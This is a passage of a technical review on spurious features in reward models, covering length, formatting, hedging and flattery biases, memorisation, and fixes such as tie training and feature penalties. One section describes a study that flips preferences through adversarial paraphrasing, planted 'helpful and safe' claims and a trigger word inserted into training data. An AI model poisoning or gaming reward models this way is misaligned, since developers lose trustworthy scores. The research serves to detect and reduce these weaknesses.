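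Rewriting twice doesn't ensure that the responses in a pair are equally good, because a list can be easier to read and a vague answer may leave out useful facts. The team therefore collected three human judgements on each pair and compared the models' choices with the majority judgement.

Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People did so about as often, so this preference is not evidence of an error, though it would have looked like the models' worst bias without the human judgements.

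For flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. They still disagreed with the majority of people on about 40% of pairs, so similar overall rates can hide frequent disagreement. Three language models used as judges were more clearly biased, preferring the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### From an imbalance in the data to a preference

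Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair had a list, raters preferred that response 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. These imbalances could have taught the models to favour lists and jargon.

On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. The correlations alone don't establish this, because the training pairs differ in many other ways.

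The test can also make a preference look stronger than it is, because it records which version scored higher but not by how much. A model that had learned the 54.4% rate exactly would add 0.18 to the score for jargon, which is enough to make it prefer the version with jargon in every pair of equal quality. A preference rate near 100% can therefore come from a small weight, so developers also need to look at the score gap.

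### Biases that persist when the right answer is known

Fein and colleagues controlled for quality by using questions with known answers. They tested three recent Skywork reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the team used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words, and a verbose correct answer of about 477 words. They compared each correct answer with the incorrect one, rather than with each other, because a reader might reasonably prefer the concise correct answer to the verbose one. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

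All five models differed significantly in accuracy depending on whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred it when it was verbose. Several newer models made more errors when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far.

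To test the effect of hedging, the team added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged version of the same answer. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Confidence is useful in a correct answer, but a reward model should still rank a hedged correct answer above a wrong one.

The flattery test used only questions on which a model had scored the correct answer highest. The user's message then suggested either a wrong or a correct answer. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

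| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer (ideal 0%) | User suggests the correct answer (ideal 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The second column shows that the DeBERTa model often stopped preferring a correct answer even when the user had suggested it, so its rankings seem to change with almost any change to the prompt. The AllenAI model almost never did this, so its 58.3% in the first column is much clearer evidence that it favors answers the user suggests.

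Fein and colleagues also identified two biases not previously described in reward models. One is a preference for answers in certain positions. In multiple-choice questions and lists of answers, results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct answer. Reordering the options doesn't change their content, so quality can't explain this effect.

The other concerns the styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the team measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward. The average magnitude of the correlations was only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This evidence is weaker because the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers, an accurate reward model will score responses in its style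 more highly.

### Removing a bias after training

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. It changes the hidden representation h before the model multiplies it by the final weights u to get the score. To correct for length, the team averages the representations of verbose correct answers and subtracts the average for concise ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction p that separates the two groups. The correction replaces h with

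h − α (p · h) p,

where α = 1 removes everything along p. The corrected score is u · h − α (p · h)(u · p).

Suppose the representation contains only measures of quality and length, and u is (0.3, 0.1). If the verbose and concise answers differ only in length, p is (0, 1), and the corrected weights are 0.3 and 0. But if the verbose answers in the sample are also better, p might be (0.6, 0.8). The corrected weights are 0.144 and −0.108, so the correction roughly halves the weight on quality and makes the model penalise length.

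The correction worked well for simple features. On RewardBench 2, correcting for length reduced the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's rewards from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after a similar correction for hedging. Fein and colleagues call these changes acceptable because any loss was significantly smaller than five points, which is a generous limit. When the models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

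Too strong a correction can discard useful information. In another test, each reward model chose a low, medium or high confidence label for an answer. The test measured how these choices correlated with whether the model ranked the correct answer first. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preferences already reflected its accuracy fairly well, and a half-strength correction left them almost unchanged.

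The method failed for flattery because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals, as quality and length do in the second case of the example. They also expect preferences for the styles of particular language models to be too complex to remove with a single direction.

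### What reward models memorise

Counterfactual pairs show whether a feature affects the score, but not how the model fits training labels that contradict that feature. Verhoeven and colleagues studied this by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five. For each pair, they took the average probability that models trained on it gave to the human choice, and subtracted the average for models not trained on it. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation.

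Suppose a user preferred a one-word answer to a long one. Models that favour length might give this choice a probability of 30% if they were trained without the pair and 90% if they were trained with it. The memorisation score would be the difference, 0.6. The models trained with the pair would have learned the exception while still favouring length in general.

The team used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community, a dataset in which all responses to a prompt come from the same language model. They labelled each response for 84 properties, such as length, politeness and refusal. They then trained a small network to predict the memorisation results from these properties and information about the users and language models.

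The reward models predicted human choices well on pairs they had not seen when people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the simpler one. They also generalised to pairs in which people preferred an answer that complied with the request, but memorised those in which people preferred a refusal. A model can therefore reach a low training loss by memorising the pairs that break the pattern, while still relying on length to score new responses.

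Some memorisation reflected how the researchers collected the data. In PRISM, the language model that wrote each response was an important factor in memorisation. In Community, the reward models memorised many choices by users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, and their English and topics did not differ noticeably from those of other users.

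Pairs with a clear human preference also benefited most from being in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memorisation, since a reward model should learn a general rule for easy pairs and memorise only the difficult ones. For PRISM, however, their training objective included the strength of each user's preference, which may explain part of the result. For Community, they estimated that strength afterwards from other users' ratings and still found the pattern.

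These associations do not establish causation, and each estimate for an unseen pair is based on only five models. A smaller replication with a larger language model led to the same conclusions.

### Searching for features without choosing them first

Revel and colleagues regressed their reward model's scores on 19 labelled features, controlling for the prompt. Harmless responses scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones with the other features held constant. Eloquence, which they had classed as unintended, added 0.81 points, down from 1.40 before training on Anthropic's data. The estimates can be misleading if eloquence correlates with some merit that isn't among the 19 features.

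Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without such a list. This network converts a model's hidden representation into a much larger set of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this method to study cases where a reward model reverses its preference even though the meaning of the responses hasn't changed.

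The study produces these reversals in three ways. The first repeatedly paraphrases the words the score is most sensitive to until the preference flips. The second adds a warning to the better response and a statement such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. The third inserts a trigger word into the training data, then adds it to prompts.

The researchers call an internal feature unstable if its difference between the two responses shifts by more than a set amount, on average, when the pair is altered. A classifier that used the autoencoder's features detected altered pairs much better than one that used the original hidden representation.

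The researchers kept searching for paraphrases until the preference flipped, so the results show that reversals are possible but not how often ordinary rewording would cause them. The added warnings are also a questionable test of stability, since a false warning arguably makes a correct answer worse. The trigger word result shows what deliberate tampering can do, but it isn't evidence of what a model learns from ordinary preference data.

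*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in the data. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps only patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another.

A model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that appears in the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava tested ordinary text classifiers by removing each pattern from a text while preserving the text's meaning, then measuring the change in the prediction. The classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and RoBERTa, a similar classifier, relied on six. They found no pattern that the classifier relied on for sentiment classification.

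They also applied the search to RewardBench 2 and found surface patterns that predict which response is correct, which a reward model could use to raise its score. They didn't run the editing stage on this benchmark, so the result doesn't show that any reward model uses these patterns.

### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Memorised labels; models that rely almost entirely on a weak cue | Any cue that predicts the label equally well in the test data |
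| RM-Bench | Preferences for length or formatting that outweigh an error | Smaller weights on style; other features |
| RewardBench 2 | Errors in several subjects; strong preferences between equally good answers | Cues that also identify its correct answers |
| RMGAP | Fixed preferences that don't change with the prompt | Features unrelated to its chosen styles |
| Counterfactual pairs | Even a small effect of the edited feature | Features nobody thought to vary; changes in quality caused by the edit |
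| Counterfactual memorisation | Training pairs that contradict what the model has learned | Shortcuts that no training pair contradicts |
| Regression on labelled features | Associations between scores and many features at once | Features missing from the list; whether a feature causes the score |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internal features that shift when responses change in chosen ways | Features that those changes don't affect |
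| Automated search of the data | Surface patterns that predict the label | Patterns the language model doesn't propose; whether a reward model uses them |

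## Which changes to data or training make the score more trustworthy?

Several changes to the data or the training objective make a score depend less on spurious features, but each needs information that ordinary preference labels don't contain. Tie training needs pairs of responses that developers know are equally good. Methods that penalise particular features need a list of those features, and methods that learn from reasons need raters who know why they made their choices.

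### Adding pairs that are equally good

Moya and colleagues propose tie training to reduce the weight that preference training can leave on spurious features. A tie is a preference pair whose two responses are equally good. Developers collect ties whose responses differ in spurious features, randomly label one response in each tie as preferred, and mix these pairs with the ordinary ones. The loss function stays the same, so the method works for both DPO and separate reward models.

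To see why random labels reduce only the spurious weight, suppose two responses have the same quality and differ in length by δ. The quality weight has no effect on their score gap, which is θ_s · δ. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin flip, the loss is

½ [−log σ(θ_s · δ) − log σ(−θ_s · δ)].

This average is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. If the model scores the longer response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the coin favours that response and 2.13 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.13. A wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it, so training reduces the length weight toward zero. The coin flip is essential, because always labelling the longer response as preferred would teach the model to reward length.

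Ordinary pairs are still necessary, since ties contain no information about quality. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ₀ the average squared length difference in those pairs, and σ² the average squared length difference in the ties. In the approximation for small score gaps, tie training multiplies the length weight by at most

α · λ₀ / (α · λ₀ + (1 − α) · σ²).

With α = 0.75, λ₀ = 1 and σ² = 5, the factor is 0.375. If tied responses differed in length no more than the responses in ordinary pairs (σ² = 1), the factor would be 0.75. Ties with a large spurious difference therefore lower the factor much more than ties with a small one. With several spurious features, Moya and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the ties don't strengthen the forces that give those features weight.

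In the running example, ties matter when the model's reading of quality is noisy. With an error variance of 1, ordinary training gave weights of 0.171 for quality and 0.114 for length. Adding ties with α = 0.75 and σ² = 5 changes the equations to

2 θ_c + 0.5 θ_s = 0.4 and 0.5 θ_c + 2.67 θ_s = 0.2,

and the weights become 0.190 and 0.039. The length weight falls to 34% of its earlier value, slightly below the bound, because quality takes over some of the work of predicting the labels. Accuracy drops from 77% to 76% when the correlation holds, and rises from 67% to 73% when it reverses.

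Ties also reduce a length weight that comes from raters' preference for long answers, provided that whoever identifies the ties doesn't share that preference. If the length weight is already zero, ties leave both weights unchanged.

### Ties in the hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training with Llama on the hotel task. They paired hotels of nearly equal utility and gave one hotel, chosen at random, the best values of the spurious attributes and the other the worst. For comparison, they also used ties in which the spurious attributes followed utility as usual, so those attributes differed little between the two hotels. In both cases, ties made up 30% of the training pairs.

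| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The middle column is a cleaner test than the one with the largest rise, from 64% to 87%. When the correlation reverses, a model can gain accuracy through another shortcut, learning to dislike large lobbies and new buildings. Neither shortcut helps when the correlation is removed. On that test, tie training improved accuracy by eight or nine points, and the two kinds of tie did about equally well.

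In a separate set of five runs, raising the share of ties from zero to 10% increased accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points. With equal numbers of ties and ordinary pairs, accuracy averaged 86.4%, compared with 64.1% without ties. The standard deviation between runs also fell from 2.9 points to 0.9.

Tie training also helped the small network that had relied on a precise shortcut. When ties made up a quarter of the data, its accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%. Ties had little effect with small training sets, where the lack of examples was a bigger problem than the shortcut.

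### Who decides that two responses are equal?

Ties were easy to find in the hotel study because a formula gave each hotel's utility. Nobody has such a formula for real responses, so a person or another model has to judge whether two are equally good.

Random mistakes in these judgements do little harm. If the true quality differences in the ties vary around zero, random labels slightly shrink the quality weight as well as the spurious weights. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties whose quality differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features, and found that the spurious weights still fell sharply.

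A consistent bias is worse. Suppose judges treat one extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of quality. In the pairs they call equal, the longer response is then 0.2 units worse in quality for each extra unit of length. Its score lead per extra unit is (θ_s − 0.2 θ_c), which random labels push to zero. With a quality weight θ_c of 0.4, the ties pull the length weight θ_s towards 0.08. Tie training can therefore correct a strong bias in ordinary labels if the tie judges have a weaker one, but it can't remove a bias that the tie judges share.

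Moya and colleagues describe three ways to construct ties. If developers know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect several features, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while preserving the content. If they don't suspect any particular feature, they can pair responses written for other prompts, which will differ in many ways at once. The RRM method uses this third kind of pair. But these responses usually differ in content too, so the argument that random labels affect only spurious weights no longer applies.

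These first experiments used synthetic data and only one language model, which had one billion parameters. Moya and colleagues list testing larger models and natural preference data as future work.

### Why some ties make reliance worse

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties to add when developers can afford only a few. They measure reliance by spurious energy, the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap. They then estimate how much adding one tie would reduce this energy:

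A = (β / 2N) · tanh(m/2) · a.

N is the number of ordinary pairs, and m is the gap between the current model's scores for the tie's two responses. If the model already scores them equally, m is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. The last factor, a, measures whether the resulting weight change would lower the spurious energy once training on the ordinary pairs has readjusted the other weights.

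The second and third factors can have opposite signs, and the tie then increases reliance. Suppose a model gives length a weight of 0.3 and the number of headings a weight of −0.1. Long responses usually have many headings, so the two weights partly offset each other. A tie between responses that differ only in headings pushes the heading weight towards zero and removes the offset. If length, headings and quality all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, moving the heading weight to zero lowers the length weight only to about 0.25. The spurious energy rises from 0.046 to 0.064, even though the heading weight is now correct.

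In a linear simulation, the researchers added each of 500 candidate ties separately and retrained the model each time. The formula correctly predicted whether the energy would rise or fall for 99.8% of the ties, and it was right about every tie it predicted would raise the energy.

Computing A requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss function. A simpler rule needs neither. It picks the ties with the largest absolute score gaps, which developers can get by running the trained model. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best rule that uses only score gaps, if the ties' spurious differences are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as the training data.

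### Testing the selection rule

The researchers tested this rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with the safe one always preferred. They inserted small blue diamonds into both responses, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response without diamonds. In the hotel task, each tie paired two versions of a hotel with the same price, distance and star rating but different details, such as the building's age and the number of employees.

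The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. The pool contained 2,000 ties.

| Task and test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

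Selection made a small number of ties more useful, but using the whole pool worked best on all three tests. The selection rule therefore saves training time but doesn't improve on the results from a large set of ties. Adding the whole pool did not reduce accuracy on the original hotel distribution, but it reduced accuracy on the original emoji distribution from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the diamonds do predict the label there.

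A single run with the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave similar results. Its accuracy on hotels with the correlation reversed was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with the 500 largest gaps.

Accuracy can also improve while the model remains sensitive to the spurious attributes. When the researchers continued training the original hotel model with all 2,000 ties instead of starting again, accuracy with the correlation removed rose from 73.4% to 86.9%. But the average squared score gap between hotels that differed only in spurious attributes also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Training from the start with the same ties reduced it to 0.5. Continued training may have increased all the score gaps, including those that reflect real differences in utility. A developer who adds ties to an already trained model should measure its response to edited features as well as its accuracy.

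In all these experiments, the researchers knew which attributes were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. The method doesn't help developers find an unknown spurious feature or construct reliable ties.

### Penalising features on a list

Developers who can name likely shortcuts but can't find equally good pairs can change the training objective instead. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose PRISM, which handles several shortcuts at once. In their theory, they treat edits such as lengthening a response or changing its tone as a mathematical group of transformations, and look for similarity measures that these transformations leave unchanged. The training objective itself needs a measurement of each listed shortcut, such as a word count or a score from a language model used as a judge.

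PRISM's loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁ K),

where K measures how similar the two responses are in the listed features. It is 1 if they match on all of them and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The preferred response therefore has to win by a larger margin when length or tone can't explain the choice. With λ₁ = 1 and a score gap of 2, a pair with matching features changes the model about twice as much as a pair with very different ones (the probabilities assigned to the wrong choice are 0.27 and 0.12). Pairs that match in length contain no information about the length weight, so the extra emphasis goes to other features, including quality.

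The required margin also changes what the score means. For a 60% preference between two equally long responses, the ordinary loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.4, but PRISM's loss with λ₁ = 1 is lowest at about 0.73. The score can still rank responses correctly, but the size of the gap no longer follows the Bradley–Terry model.

A second term in the objective penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each listed feature, measured over a batch of responses. This works well if the listed features are unrelated to quality. In the running example, however, better responses tend to be longer, so even the intended reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length. A very strong penalty would force the learned reward's correlation with length to zero, and the best-fitting weights would then be about 0.4 for quality and −0.2 for length. A response that is one unit worse than its rival and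 four units shorter would then score 0.4 points higher. The penalty has replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. Some recent reward models seem to have ended up with the same preference for short answers after their developers tried to remove length bias.

Ye and colleagues report that PRISM consistently improved the reward model's accuracy on data unlike its training data and made the resulting policies depend less on shortcuts. They also prove a bound on the method's error on new data. But the objective still depends on which shortcut features are listed. When a listed feature correlates with real quality, a moderate penalty is safer than a strong one.

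### Dividing the representation

Another approach splits the network's hidden representation into an intended part and a spurious part, then computes the reward from the intended part alone. But preference labels may not be enough to determine this split, because a part that contains only response length can sometimes predict the labels equally well.

One way to guide the division is to forbid the intended part from containing anything that predicts length, but this has the same weakness as PRISM's correlation penalty. If the differences in quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, the portion of the quality difference uncorrelated with length is Δc − 0.5 Δs, and a reward based on it penalises long answers.

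Comparing responses of equal quality avoids this problem, because any difference between them must be spurious. Data from several sources can also help if the link between quality and the label is the same in every source but the link between length and the label varies. This assumes that no spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every source, which would be false if raters everywhere favoured a confident tone.

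### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can supply some of the missing information by explaining their choices. Suppose the better response is always longer, so that a weight of 0.4 on accuracy alone fits the labels as well as a weight of 0.4 on length alone. If a rater adds "the second answer gets the date wrong", developers can apply the logistic loss to only the part of the score that reflects accuracy. That comparison then has no effect on the length weight.

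ReCouPLe, a method published in March 2026, uses raters' reasons in reward learning. This approach requires raters to report accurately what influenced them. Someone who chose an answer because it was flattering may sincerely say that it was clearer. A reason can also be too vague to separate the features. "More thorough" could refer to how fully an answer covers the question or to its length, and a model that learns what raters usually mean by the phrase could again prefer longer answers.

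### When the weight moves to another feature

Suppressing one spurious feature can make others more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues report that penalising length moved optimisation onto other spurious features.

The effect can begin when the reward model is trained. Suppose the running example has two spurious features, length and headings, and that quality, length and headings have pairwise correlations of 0.5. Raters judge by quality alone, but the model measures quality with an error variance of 1. The table shows the best-fitting weights after different repairs, calculated with the approximation for small score gaps. Ties make up a quarter of the data, and σ² is 5 for each feature they vary.

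| Repair | Quality | Length | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Ties that differ only in length | 0.168 | 0.024 | 0.104 |
| Length weight fixed at zero | 0.171 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Ties that differ in both, independently | 0.183 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Error variance in quality reduced to 0.1 | 0.348 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Fixing the length weight at zero raises the weight on headings by more than 40%, because headings partly replace length as a predictor of quality. A test for length bias would still show complete success.

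Optimising a policy adds to the effect even if the other weights stay the same. Suppose quality, length and headings are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 across the reference model's responses, and the reward gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The best policy at a KL divergence of 2 raises quality by 1.38 standard deviations and headings by 0.46. If a penalty cancels the length weight, the best policy at the same divergence raises quality by 1.90 and headings by 0.63. None of the permitted divergence is used on length any more, so the policy moves further in every other direction the reward favours. The penalty is still worthwhile here because quality also rises, but it would do more harm if the remaining features were worse than long answers.

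This is a problem for any repair that targets a fixed list of features, including length penalties, PRISM and corrections that remove one direction from a trained model's representation. Tie training has the same weakness when the tied responses differ only in attributes developers know about, as they did in the hotel and emoji experiments. It is less vulnerable when the tied responses differ in many features at once, because it can then reduce the weights on features nobody has named. It still misses any feature that is the same in both responses of every tie.

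In the table, a more accurate measure of quality works best because it makes both spurious features unnecessary. For a real reward model, that could mean checking facts, running code or training a larger network on harder examples. These changes can't help if the raters themselves reward headings.
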